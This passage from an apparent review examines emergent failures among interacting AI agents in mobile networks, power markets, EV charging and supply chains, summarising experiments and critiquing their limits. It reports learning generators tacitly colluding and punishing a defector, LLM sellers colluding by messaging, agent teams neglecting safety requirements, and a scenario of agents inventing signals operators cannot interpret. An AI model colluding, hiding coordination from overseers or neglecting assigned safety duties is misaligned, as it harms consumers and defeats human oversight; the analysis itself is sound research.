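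A follow-up paper, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), looked for the cause. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the researchers made it impossible to do both. Each team had a manager and eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of all the models, so results on one task are a poor guide to another.

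Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own part of the work, tended to leave problems elsewhere alone, and often did not test the finished program. Reviews and a group chat did not reliably help. Teams behaved like single agents again when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one coder had authority to enforce them anywhere in it.

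These results apply only indirectly to infrastructure. The researchers designed the tasks so that safety and business goals conflicted, and measured how the agents chose between them. A grid controller that follows a voltage limit makes no such choice. But operators who divide maintenance or incident response among several AI agents could well find that the agents also neglect problems that none of them is responsible for.

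The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes further, attributing safety mainly to which agents communicate and in what order. It describes early judgements spreading through a group whether or not they are correct. The sepsis experiment does not fit so strong a claim, because the gap ranged from one point to 59 depending on the model, even though the teams had the same structure throughout.

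### Known precedents and missing analysis

Many failures that operators call unforeseeable had precedents, and on one view they surprised people because nobody had done the analysis. Mogul listed oscillation and unwanted synchronisation in 2006, and Roozbehani and colleagues warned in 2011 that real-time prices could destabilise electricity markets. Retries are also a familiar danger, and an operator may be able to find a retry loop from a diagram of the system and some arithmetic, without lengthy testing. Analysts can use hazard analysis methods such as STPA to search a design for unsafe interactions without estimating failure rates.

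This objection is largely right about the kinds of failure that occur, but it is less convincing about particular events, partly because, as Carhart and colleagues warned, hindsight makes an event look more foreseeable than it was. Before an outage, the loop that will cause it is one of a great many possible interactions, most of which will never do any harm. Analysts can work through every mechanism they know, but they cannot tell whether they have missed any.

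Analysis is also poor at showing that a failure is very unlikely. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses often support claims of very low accident risk that turn out to be wrong, and he does not attribute this to dishonesty. So it is reasonable to expect operators to find a retry loop, but a search that finds nothing does not justify claiming that the system will fail only once in a million hours.

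### The National Academies' conclusions

The National Academies committee studied machine learning in physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, using knowledge up to the end of 2024. It concluded that current machine-learning components do not meet safety-critical standards, because they rely on statistical assumptions that underweight rare events and because they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

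The committee contrasts 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with the 99.9999999% that it says safety-critical systems commonly require. The comparison is rough because ImageNet accuracy is measured per image, whereas aviation's limit of one failure in a billion is per hour. For software that handles ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's standard of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights allows only about three failures in a quadrillion inputs. But many misread images cause no accident, because the next image or another sensor corrects the mistake.

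Better models alone will not close the gap, so the committee wants engineers to design systems that stay safe when a learned component is wrong. A car might combine its cameras with radar, or slow down when its vision system is uncertain. Such safeguards are also limited, because a detector that checks whether conditions are suitable for the system may itself use machine learning and make mistakes, and no method reliably recognises every new kind of object.

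The National Academies committee also found that methods for proving properties of neural networks were orders of magnitude behind the vision models then in use, and that applying them to large language models was not feasible. Developers must therefore rely on testing, but machine-learning researchers mostly test components in isolation, usually only for accuracy. The committee found major gaps in the science and practice of testing integrated systems. It recommended realistic test grounds, accurate digital twins, and independent investigation of incidents and near misses.

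## Testbed experiments on AI controllers in mobile phone networks

Mobile networks allow unusually direct experiments on emergent behaviour, because their newest design lets operators run AI controllers from competing companies on the same equipment. Researchers have run these controllers separately and then together, and several groups have tried to predict their combined behaviour from the separate runs.

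### How an open radio network works

A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. In the Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN) design, a base station consists of separate parts with published interfaces, so an operator can combine products from different vendors. The O-RAN Alliance, a consortium of operators, vendors and researchers, writes the specifications.

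The design also includes two platforms for control programs, many of which use machine learning. Programs on the faster platform, called xApps, act every 10 milliseconds to one second, for example to divide spectrum among users. Programs on the slower platform, called rApps, take more than a second per decision and often set policies that xApps carry out. Both kinds receive measurements from the base stations and send back new settings. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) puts the number of adjustable settings at more than 2,000 per cell, the area that one base station transmitter covers.

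A single program controlling everything would avoid conflicts, but *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes this as impractical because the program would have to choose among too many combinations of settings in real time. Operators could also avoid running programs with opposing goals at the same time, but they would lose the benefits of both, even when the two would not interfere.

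### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three ways in which programs can interfere with one another.

- Direct conflict: two programs set the same parameter. An energy-saving program asks a base station to transmit at low power, while a coverage program asks for high power.
- Indirect conflict: two programs set different parameters that affect the same performance measure. One changes how much spectrum a service receives and the other changes the transmit power, and both alter download speeds.
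- Implicit conflict: nothing visible links the two programs, and the problem appears only when both run. In one simulated case, each program has learned to keep total transmit power within a budget. One then moves phones to a particular cell, the other raises that cell's power to serve them, and the total exceeds the budget.

Researchers distinguish indirect from implicit conflicts in different ways. Brach del Prever and colleagues distinguish them by whether the link is known, so an implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once somebody discovers the link. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, call a conflict implicit when one program's parameter changes another's. Results for "implicit conflicts" are therefore not always comparable across papers.

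### Energy saving against traffic steering

Wadud and colleagues describe a conflict between an energy-saving program and a load balancer, which steers traffic away from crowded cells. For example, cell A might serve 30 phones while its neighbour, cell B, serves five.

The load balancer measures the traffic in each cell and finds that cell A is overloaded. It changes an offset that phones use to compare signals, so that they switch to cell B more readily. The energy saver measures little activity in B and lowers B's transmit power. Phones then move to B just as its signal weakens, and some get a poor connection while others fail to complete the move. Both programs measured correctly, and each made a reasonable change to a different setting.

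If the energy saver keeps B's power low, service there stays poor. Phones may also return to A and crowd it again, so the load balancer sends them back to B. If the energy saver raises B's power when phones arrive and lowers it when they leave, the two programs can keep the phones moving back and forth. As in the battery charger example, the cause is a delayed response to a measurement that has since changed.

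Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *ZODIAC*, simulated a load balancer and an energy saver that changed the same handover settings, which determine when a phone changes cell. Phones switched back and forth between cells, and downloads slowed. This conflict was direct, so the same two goals can conflict in different ways depending on which settings the programs control.

### Running the programs together

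The PACIFISTA experiments used Colosseum, an emulator in which software-controlled radios communicate under reproduced real radio conditions, here those of a district of Rome. One base station served six devices and had 50 blocks of spectrum to divide among three types of service. A throughput program and an energy-saving program both set the number of blocks for the service with the heaviest traffic.

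The throughput program alone delivered a median of about 4 Mbit/s, and the energy saver alone used only about five blocks. When both ran, the allocation jumped between high and low values. Throughput fell to about half of what the throughput program achieved alone, yet the network used more spectrum than with the energy saver alone. The paper's abstract gives smaller losses, with a 16% drop in throughput for programs with similar goals and up to 30% worse performance for programs with conflicting ones.

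The experiment is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears, because neither of the two programs had learned anything or reacted to the network. Each drew a new setting at random around its own fixed average every quarter of a second. The jumps therefore came from the programs overwriting each other's settings, not from a feedback loop. Wadud and colleagues nevertheless cite the 50% loss as an example of control loops becoming unstable.

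Brach del Prever and colleagues also tested three programs that had learned by trial and error and shared goals. The two that allocated spectrum conflicted very little. The experiment therefore does not show what learned programs with opposing goals would do.

*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, March 2026), a follow-up, used two programs that did react to the network, though by simple rules. One added three blocks of spectrum at a time to serve users who requested more, and the other removed three at a time to save energy. It again used Colosseum, with one base station and three devices.

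Timing had a large effect on the outcome. When two programs act equally often, the network can oscillate between their settings. When one acts much more often, its settings prevail. The prediction method assumes that the latest command always applies, so it weights each program by how often it acts. If the energy saver acts every 2 seconds and the throughput program every 10, the energy saver's weight is

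(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/10) = 5/6

The method then predicts that the network will behave as it does under the energy saver alone for five sixths of the time, and as it does under the throughput program for the rest. A small offset in timing can also matter. If both programs act once a second but one always acts 0.2 seconds after the other, the earlier program's setting is in force for only a fifth of the time.

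The prediction was good for throughput. Across three timing arrangements, the share of measurements below any given speed differed from the prediction by at most 17 percentage points. The prediction was worse for spectrum allocation, where the gap reached 45 points when the energy saver acted five times as often. The energy saver always left enough spectrum to meet users' requests, so in the joint run it seldom reached the low allocations it had used alone. The other program had changed its behaviour, which the method assumes does not happen. Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall when programs react strongly to each other, which is also when oscillation is most likely.

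### Finding conflicts before deployment

A direct conflict is easy to find, because each program comes with a list of the settings it controls and an operator can compare the lists. For the other two kinds, the operator needs to know how settings affect performance. In one method, when a performance measure misses its target, a detector looks up which setting changed last, which program changed it and which other programs depend on it. Wadud and colleagues trained neural networks to classify the conflicts and report near-perfect accuracy at 3.2 times the speed of fixed rules. They generated the training conflicts artificially, so the accuracy may not carry over to conflicts unlike the ones they generated.

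PACIFISTA tests each program alone in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the network, before deployment. It records how often the program chooses each setting and the resulting performance, then compares the records of two programs. The more the records differ, the higher the severity score, which ranges from zero to one. The operator sets a limit on this score and does not deploy a program that would exceed it.

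Disagreement over settings is a poor measure of harm. Two of the random programs chose very different amounts of spectrum for time-critical traffic, but the effect on the queue of waiting data scored only 0.01, because that service had so little traffic that even the smaller allocation was enough. The same two programs had a severity score of 0.59 for the service with heavy traffic. A conflict that is harmless at night could therefore be serious at rush hour, so PACIFISTA needs a separate profile for each set of conditions.

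To find links between settings and performance, Sharma and colleagues simulated one base station and one device 1,000 times, with random values for transmit power, bandwidth, spectrum blocks and number of antennas. They then trained a machine-learning model to predict performance from the settings, and used an explanation method called SHAP to estimate how much each setting contributed. When two settings strongly affect the same measure, programs that control them may conflict. They also used causal inference to estimate the size of each effect. For example, one extra decibel of transmit power raised throughput by about 0.04 Mbit/s on average.

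The best model explained 94% of the variation in throughput and 99% of the variation in transmission errors. These figures measure how well the model fits the simulation, not how often it detects conflicts, since Sharma and colleagues ran no xApps. They were surprised to find that bandwidth hardly affected throughput, and suggest that the strong effect of transmit power hid its effect. The random settings made cause and effect easier to separate than in a live network, where programs choose settings in response to traffic and radio conditions.

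All methods that rely on separate runs have a further limit, which Fang and colleagues prove. Their model of the network with programs A and B is, in simplified form,

next state = baseline + effect of A + effect of B + joint effect

When either A or B runs alone, the other program's settings stay at their defaults, so the joint effect is zero by definition. Suppose each program alone raises throughput by 5 Mbit/s. Together they might raise it by 10 or lower it by 10, and the records from separate runs would be identical in both cases, no matter how many runs were recorded.

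ZODIAC assumes that the joint effect of the two programs has some maximum size. It learns from separate runs how each program behaves and how the network responds, then searches for starting conditions and phone movements likely to produce a conflict. It gives less weight to conditions for which its models' predictions differ. Fang and colleagues then ran both programs together in a simulator to check ZODIAC's 20 highest-ranked conflicts.

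| Simulated case | Real conflicts in ZODIAC's top 20 | Best rival search | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, small network | 91% | 85.5% | 11.5% |
| Indirect, small network | 82.5% | 77.5% | 12% |
| Implicit, small network | 78% | 71% | 7.5% |
| Direct, more realistic simulator | 75% | 68.5% | 5.5% |

The programs in these tests learned by trial and error, so the results are better evidence about learned controllers than those from the random programs. They also suggest that separate runs can be useful despite the proof, at least when joint effects are modest. ZODIAC's lead over the best rival is only 5 to 7 percentage points, although the abstract claims more than 20%.

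These percentages do not measure how many conflicts the search missed. The random-search column also does not show how common conflicts are, because the researchers adjusted their definition of a conflict until random search found one about 10% of the time. In the direct cases on the small network, a conflict meant only that the two programs gave different commands, whether or not users noticed.

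A detector can also be too cautious to be useful. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing among 17 xApps to meet new operator requests without breaking existing commitments. In ten simulated cases, a version of PACIFISTA with a strict limit met every commitment in six, and a version of Sharma and colleagues' method did so in seven, but neither accepted any new requests. With a looser limit, the PACIFISTA version accepted one request and met every commitment in only one case.

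AI agents based on a language model met every commitment in nine cases on average and accepted about 15 of the 29 new requests. Six of the 29 were deliberately impossible. The comparison with other methods favours the agents, because they could deploy a choice, observe the result and try again up to nine times, while the other methods had one attempt. On a commercial network, each failed attempt could disrupt service for users.

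Li and colleagues also tested the agents on a real radio cell with two commercial modems. One program was already limiting a modem to about 2 Mbit/s when the operator asked to cap that modem's modulation level at 4. This level determines how much data each signal carries. The agents found no obstacle beforehand, but the level stayed at 9. After three attempts, they rejected the request and classed the problem as an implicit conflict. This is a small case, but the conflict occurred on real equipment and the checks before deployment had missed it.

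### When the digital twin is wrong

An operator could first try each combination on a digital twin, provided the twin matches the network. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the twin does not match. They simulated seven cells with 42 devices, most near cell edges, where interference is strongest. In the central cell, an energy-saving program requested a transmit power of 0.01 watts and a coverage program requested about 40 watts.

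A third program chose a compromise by using the twin to predict the result of 21 power levels. With an accurate twin, it found the best level. The researchers then made the twin overestimate the neighbouring cells' power by 10 decibels, a factor of ten. When the program kept using the twin's predictions, total throughput was about 53 Mbit/s. A safer version compared each prediction with the actual result and, once the error grew too large, returned to the best setting it had already tried. It maintained about 64 Mbit/s.

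The safeguard helped little when the operator gave more weight to saving energy, because the twin's error then happened to push the power towards a good level. The safeguard also needs an accurate twin during a warm-up period and a network whose best setting changes slowly. Almohammedi and colleagues used the same simulator for the twin and the "live" network, so the twin had only the one error they introduced. They also chose the threshold for distrusting the twin using the same runs whose results they reported. A twin of a real network could be wrong in many ways at once, and the best setting could change before the program relearned it.

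### From testbeds to commercial networks

In the Colosseum experiments, researchers ran each program alone and then both together under the same radio conditions, so they could attribute the difference in results to the combination. An experiment with one base station cannot reproduce the conflict between load balancing and energy saving, which involves phones moving between cells. The evidence for that conflict comes from simulations.

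None of this work shows how often conflicts occur in commercial networks. The researchers chose programs with opposing goals to study conflicts, whereas an operator would have reason to avoid obvious clashes. But an operator may run many more programs, from vendors who never tested them together. Wadud and colleagues explain that safety and reliability rules restrict experiments on live networks, and that most xApps are not open source, so outsiders cannot easily reproduce a combination that an operator runs.

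None of these studies includes an operator's report of a conflict in a working network. Almohammedi and colleagues describe a demonstration with products from several vendors, in which an energy-saving rApp and a traffic-steering xApp needed careful coordination to avoid worsening service for users. Deutsche Telekom staff helped write both papers by Brach del Prever and colleagues, and Nokia Bell Labs staff helped write *ZODIAC*, so the industry evidently takes the problem seriously. But without records from working networks, these experiments cannot show whether such conflicts cause a noticeable share of dropped calls and slow connections.

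## Simulations of learning agents in electricity grids and markets

Researchers can't freely experiment on a national power grid, so most of the evidence about learning agents in electricity comes from simulations. A few studies of real markets and households help check the simulations.

A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generation has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls below its standard value, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe. If it falls too far, protective equipment disconnects customers or power stations. Voltage varies more locally and has to stay within limits on every street. Rooftop panels or car chargers can push it out of range even when national supply matches demand. Much of the planning is done through markets, where owners of generators and batteries submit bids for periods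 of an hour or a few minutes, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers that the lines can carry.

Automated bidding is routine for large batteries. In Australia, the programs Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic place the bids for two thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known (Eschenbaum, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, 2026). Many other uses are still proposals. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) describes agents that choose between grid and battery power for their own buildings, under a cap on the buildings' total draw. In *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), a hospital, a small factory and a housing complex trade power on a simulated local network.

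### The Fraunhofer scenario

In a December 2025 study for Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius and colleagues imagined a grid with AI agents at four levels. In each home, an energy manager controls the heating, appliances, solar panels and battery to keep the bill low. An aggregator combines many homes into a virtual power plant, selling their spare power and flexibility as if the homes were one power station. National operators use agents to forecast demand, relieve overloaded lines and allocate reserves. Other agents trade power and coordinate frequency across borders. Most of these agents are hypothetical, and Darius and colleagues acknowledge that people in control rooms run today's grids.

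The study describes scenarios but contains no measurements. Each of its four patterns is based on earlier work by others, so how convincing the patterns are depends on how relevant that work is to a power grid.

In this scenario, herding begins with news such as a favourable forecast for renewable energy. Trading programs that scan the news treat it as a signal to buy, which raises the price slightly. Programs that follow trends then buy because the price is rising. The trade press reports the rise, which brings in more buyers, until the price no longer reflects the cost of generation. A power station failure or a wave of profit-taking then makes it crash. A favourable forecast is an odd trigger, since plentiful wind and sun usually make power cheaper, but a forecast of scarcity could start the same chain. Rekik and colleagues (2014) simulated investors in an artificial financial market,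 and Chang and colleagues (2020) studied the shares of energy companies during crises such as the COVID-19 pandemic, but neither studied trading in electricity itself.

In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without any agreement. One company's bidding software tries a slightly higher price. A rival's software detects this and raises its own price, because it can keep its share of the market and earn more on each sale. The first company's increase is now profitable, so its software holds the new price or goes higher. A supplier that sells the same software to several competitors could produce the same result by giving them all the same pricing rules. In earlier work close to this scenario, Paudel and Das (2024) simulated competing car-charging companies that set prices by trial and error. They found values between 0.14 and 0.45 on an index of collusion, a level that Darius and colleagues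 call moderate.

In the scenario, prices move chaotically when different types of trading agents share a market. Trend-followers amplify every rise. Contrarians dampen the swings by selling when prices look too high and buying when they look too low. Manipulators make small purchases to imitate the start of a trend, wait for trend-followers to push up the price, and then sell to them. Together, these agents produce bubbles of unpredictable size and timing. The study cites Byrd (2025), who explored trading agents that distort market sentiment, but this supports only the manipulators' role. The study infers the chaos by analogy with other systems that combine fast amplification with slow damping.

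The last pattern is signalling that people cannot interpret. Agents that each see only part of the grid learn to invent and exchange short signals, because this helps them hold frequency and voltage steady. Operators who monitor the signals cannot tell normal traffic from a fault or an attack. The signals also suit only familiar conditions. The study extrapolates that when something unusual happens, or an attacker inserts false signals, coordination breaks down, agents take the wrong actions, and overloads spread into a cascading failure. Lazaridou and colleagues (2016) had shown that agents can develop their own symbols to cooperate. In the closest experiment, by Zhang and colleagues (2022), agents on a smart grid learned when a message was worth sending. They sent up to 30–40% fewer messages and kept the voltage at least as stable as before.

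### Collusion among learning generators

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) have since tested the collusion pattern in a simulated power market with four competing generators on a seven-node grid. Each generator used a reinforcement learning program, which tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more. Nobody instructed the programs to cooperate. Each program chose how steeply its generator's asking price rose with output, then received that generator's sales and profit and the price at every node, but not its rivals' bids.

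The experiment covered 18 versions of the market, which varied in the level of demand, the gap between the generators' costs, and whether the power lines had capacity limits. Without these limits, prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level, which is the price if every generator bid its true cost. With limits, the mark-ups were much larger, especially when demand was high and costs were similar. A full line keeps out cheap power from elsewhere and leaves the local generator with little competition, so a high price alone is not evidence of collusion.

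To test for collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou picked three suspicious versions and forced one generator to pursue short-term profit. In the two versions with low demand, its rivals cut their bids for a while, making the move less profitable, and later returned to their old bids, much as a cartel punishes a disloyal member. In the version with medium demand, the rivals did not respond this way, and the researchers attribute the high prices there to the limits of the grid.

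They then retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. The punishment disappeared, as expected if it had been strategic, but bids did not consistently fall. The generators had apparently learned to defend high prices that would largely have existed anyway because of the grid.

The set-up also favoured collusion. The researchers adapted their grid from one designed to allow strong collusion, and demand stayed constant within each run. During training, but not during bidding, the software that evaluated each generator's choices could use information about the whole market. Training took 100,000 rounds, equivalent to more than 11 years of hourly auctions or almost a year of five-minute ones. A company would presumably train its software in a simulator first, but the collusion might not continue in a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic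 Collusion* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which collusion broke down when learned policies were moved from the training environment to the market.

Real bids from Australia suggest that prices can rise in a simpler way, when rival firms use the same bidding software. Eschenbaum examined whether large batteries could have earned more by offering extra power at a lower price during the evening peak. The batteries missed out on such profits when the lower price would have hurt rival firms' batteries that used the same software. The best-fitting estimate gives those rivals' profits about as much weight as the owner's. The effect appeared only where one supplier's software controlled more than roughly 30% of the battery capacity with bids close to the market price. None of Eschenbaum's 500 comparison groups of batteries with different software explained the bids as well. The estimated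 cost to consumers is about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids would have stayed the same.

This fits the version of the Fraunhofer pattern in which competitors share a supplier. One supplier's software was bidding for several owners, so this is not evidence that separate programs learned to cooperate. It is also unclear from the bids whether the software learned this behaviour or follows fixed rules.

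The shared software also led to herding. In July 2025 the Australian market began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held. Bids from batteries running the same software then moved together more closely, although they also responded better to real scarcity.

### Chargers and batteries that create new peaks

If every electric car in a neighbourhood charges in the cheapest hour of the night, that hour can become the new peak and overload the local transformer. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 38 simulations of cars that charge in response to price, and almost all produced a new peak. But in 34 of the simulations, the price did not depend on how many cars were charging.

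Hirth simulated 100 households that share a transformer, with German prices from 2025 and price-responsive cars in up to half of the homes. Across the country, that would mean 9.5 million cars able to draw 105 GW, well above Germany's normal peak demand and enough to affect the price. In a second version of the model, charging in a cheap hour raised that hour's price, so the cars spread out over more hours. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) applied the same method to home batteries. In both studies, peak load is the average load in the busiest 1% of hours.

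| Result | Fixed prices | Prices that respond to charging |
|---|---|---|
| Cars in half of homes: change in local peak | +260% | +5% |
| Share of homes with cars at which the peak passes its old level | 5–10% | about 35% |
| Batteries in half of homes: change in local peak | +83% | −6% |
| Share of homes with batteries at which the peak passes its old level | 15–20% | never, up to 50% |

The figures for cars allow for the homes' 18% higher electricity use. Without this adjustment, the peak with responsive prices rises by about a quarter. The batteries, however, made the local grid steadier. They all charged or all discharged at full power in 169 hours of the year with fixed prices, compared with 7 hours with responsive prices.

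These results suggest that the earlier studies were too pessimistic, but the results depend on strong assumptions. The cars and batteries do not learn. Each household follows its cheapest schedule with perfect knowledge of a month's prices, and the model solves directly for the equilibrium, where no household would gain by changing its schedule. Hirth explains how a real market could fail to reach that equilibrium. Households usually receive their prices the day before. If thousands of identical batteries face almost equal prices, they all charge in the slightly cheaper hour. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive, so charging can keep switching between hours without settling. Differences between batteries help to prevent this.

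A national price also cannot prevent high local peaks in a neighbourhood with far more electric cars than average. When Hirth concentrated the cars in a quarter of local grids, the peak there rose by about three quarters, even with responsive prices. A fixed cheap period can also cause herding without any AI. In a British trial by Lopez Garcia and colleagues (2026), low-income households received batteries and a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. Their demand then peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above the old evening peak.

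### Cars that learn to avoid the crowd

In *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles*, Rate, Le Guern and colleagues (2026) simulated cars that learn. Twenty cars shared one transformer, and power was cheapest when the sun was strongest. If too many cars tried to charge at once, the simulator disconnected some at random, and those cars earned no reward for that period.

Cars that always picked the cheapest times did very well when the transformer could serve every car, but did worst when capacity was tight because they all kept picking the same times. Learning cars reached their target charge more often, although they never communicated. Each car could learn from its own failed attempts which times were crowded. It could not have learned this from the price alone, which depended only on sunshine.

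The learning method also affected the results. One method, Linear Thompson Sampling, estimates the likely reward for each time slot and assumes that the odds do not change. Another, PPO, improves a whole charging strategy in small steps. Each worked well when every car used it. In a mixed test, ten cars used each method and only 30% of the cars could charge at once. The Thompson cars quickly found a good pattern, but their results later got worse as the PPO cars learned to charge around them. The PPO cars needed about 500 days of experience to outperform the Thompson cars.

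Agents that train together can also learn to spread out their demand. In *An Efficient Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for EV Charging Network Control* (2023), peak demand was 1.18 times the average when three charging agents trained jointly and 1.33 times when they trained separately.

### How far the results depend on the set-up

A strategy that works for one household can fail when many adopt it. *PowerMarketJax* (2026) reports a simulated market in which 1,200 households with batteries trade every 15 minutes. A single household that charged at midday and discharged in the evening gained about €1.13 a day. The gain shrank as others copied the schedule, and it became a loss once 210 to 240 households were using it, because their trades raised the midday price and lowered the evening price. The most profitable learning program cut the average daily cost from €1.20 to between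 €0.69 and €0.77. It sold the battery's initial energy and then left the battery nearly empty, while other programs charged it every midday.

Whether pricing programs collude can also depend on how they learn. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes work by Asker and colleagues in a simple market, where programs that learned only from the prices they had charged could keep prices close to the monopoly level, while those that also estimated what other prices would have earned set competitive prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* reports that enough random experimentation also prevents collusion in Q-learning, the method used in most such experiments. It also reports little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

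*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market with five sellers and five buyers, all based on language models. Groups of sellers running different models were not always less prone to collude than groups running a single model, so mixing models is not a reliable safeguard against collusion. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another, and they did so in ordinary language that a supervisor could have read.

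The mix of power sources matters too. Hirth cites a Dutch simulation by Verzijlbergh and colleagues in which prices responded to charging. Cars raised the peak on a local cable by 47% when the country had 15 GW of wind power, but created no new peak when it had 2 GW. Lilienkamp and colleagues modelled more than 16,000 German local grids as part of a European market. Even with responsive prices, car charging reached as much as 40 GW in a single hour, a much more worrying result than Hirth's own.

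These models also cannot show some of the most dangerous behaviour, such as rapid swings like those in the battery charger example. Hirth's model works mostly in hourly steps, that of Rate and colleagues works in 15-minute steps, and the market model of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou does not model frequency. They can show high prices and overloaded transformers, but none of them has tested the Fraunhofer scenario's assumption that a disorderly market can lead to a blackout.

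## Experiments on automated ordering and route choice

In supply chains and road traffic, as in electricity markets, each company or driver sees only part of the system and mostly acts for itself. Experiments on ordering have an advantage over the electricity simulations because researchers can compare AI agents with people who have played the same game.

### The bullwhip effect

The bullwhip effect is the growth of small changes in customers' purchases into large swings in orders further up a supply chain. It can happen even when every company behaves sensibly. Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each keep one week's sales in stock, and customers who have always bought 100 cases a week start buying 105. The retailer orders 105 cases to replace what it sold and 5 more to raise its stock, which makes 110. The wholesaler has now sold 110, so it orders 110 plus another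 10. Every company follows the same rule:

order = this week's sales + (this week's sales − last week's sales)

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 110 | 140 |
| 4 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 100 |

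In this example, which assumes instant delivery, a lasting 5% rise in sales makes the factory produce 180 cases one week and 20 the next. Delivery delays make the swings worse because buyers who overlook goods already on their way order them again.

Researchers study the effect in the beer game, which Jay Forrester developed at MIT in the 1950s. Four players each run one of the four companies and decide every week how much to order from the next company up the chain. They may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Holding a case in stock typically costs $0.50 a week, and an unfilled order for a case costs $1. *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022) describes the classic version, in which customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on.

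Researchers usually measure the swings by dividing the variance of a company's orders by the variance of customer demand. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated an ordering rule that earlier research had fitted to human players. In their chain, which has an importer in place of the distributor, the ratios from retailer to factory were 0.75, 1.32, 2.48 and 3.76.

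### Language models against student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, replaced all four players with AI agents running the same language model and compared their total costs with those of teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech students. The best set-up used Llama 4 Maverick, limited each agent's budget and told every agent what customers were currently buying. Its costs were 67% lower than the average student team's. The budget limit alone cut costs by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 25% for GPT-5 mini, because it stopped agents from placing huge orders when they ran out of stock.

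A follow-up, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), reports that with no budget limit or shared data, GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33% below the student average, and a small Qwen model 77% below. Costs were much higher with older models, at more than twice the student average for GPT-4o mini and nearly four times for Llama 3.3 70B.

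The student average is a weak benchmark, however. It comes from 11 teams whose costs over 20 weeks ranged from about $700 to $8,800, after the researchers excluded a team with costs of $208,920. The average was $3,207, but the median was $1,735, which is less than GPT-5 mini's average of $2,142. The result for Qwen is more robust, since its average of $728 was lower than the costs of ten of the 11 teams.

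Costs also differed widely between runs of the same model. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version 30 times per model with identical customer demand. With GPT-5 mini, the supply chain's costs averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst run. With Qwen, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, but the differences grew further up the chain and over time. This happened even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help.

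Retraining helped only when the agents learned together. Long and colleagues trained one shared Qwen model on the experience of all four companies, and average cost fell from $1,585 to $952. When they trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training. Optimising each part separately harmed the system as a whole, as it does in selfish route choice.

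These games had one product, one supplier at each stage, fixed delivery times and a single demand pattern. In real supply chains, buyers can switch suppliers, prices change, and companies may use different models.

### Whether the swings grow or shrink

A company can avoid swings by holding far too much stock, so small swings do not necessarily mean low costs. Three studies from 2026 measured the swings directly and got different results.

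Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran teams of DeepSeek and GPT models in a supply-chain game where customers bought a random number of units from 0 to 8. Orders became significantly more variable further up the chain, even though the range of demand was known. The average variance of the models' orders was between 29 and 58, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two studies of people. A few extreme players account for most of that gap. The median variances were 12 to 23 for the models and 20 and 31 for people, so a typical model's orders were only somewhat steadier than a typical person's.

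Jiang and colleagues also found that a simple rule based on recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect, while agents trained by reinforcement learning did. Letting the language models see the other companies' stock and backlogs reduced the swings in every team. Long and colleagues had found that stock information often made the effect worse, so the benefit of sharing it seems to depend on the model or the set-up.

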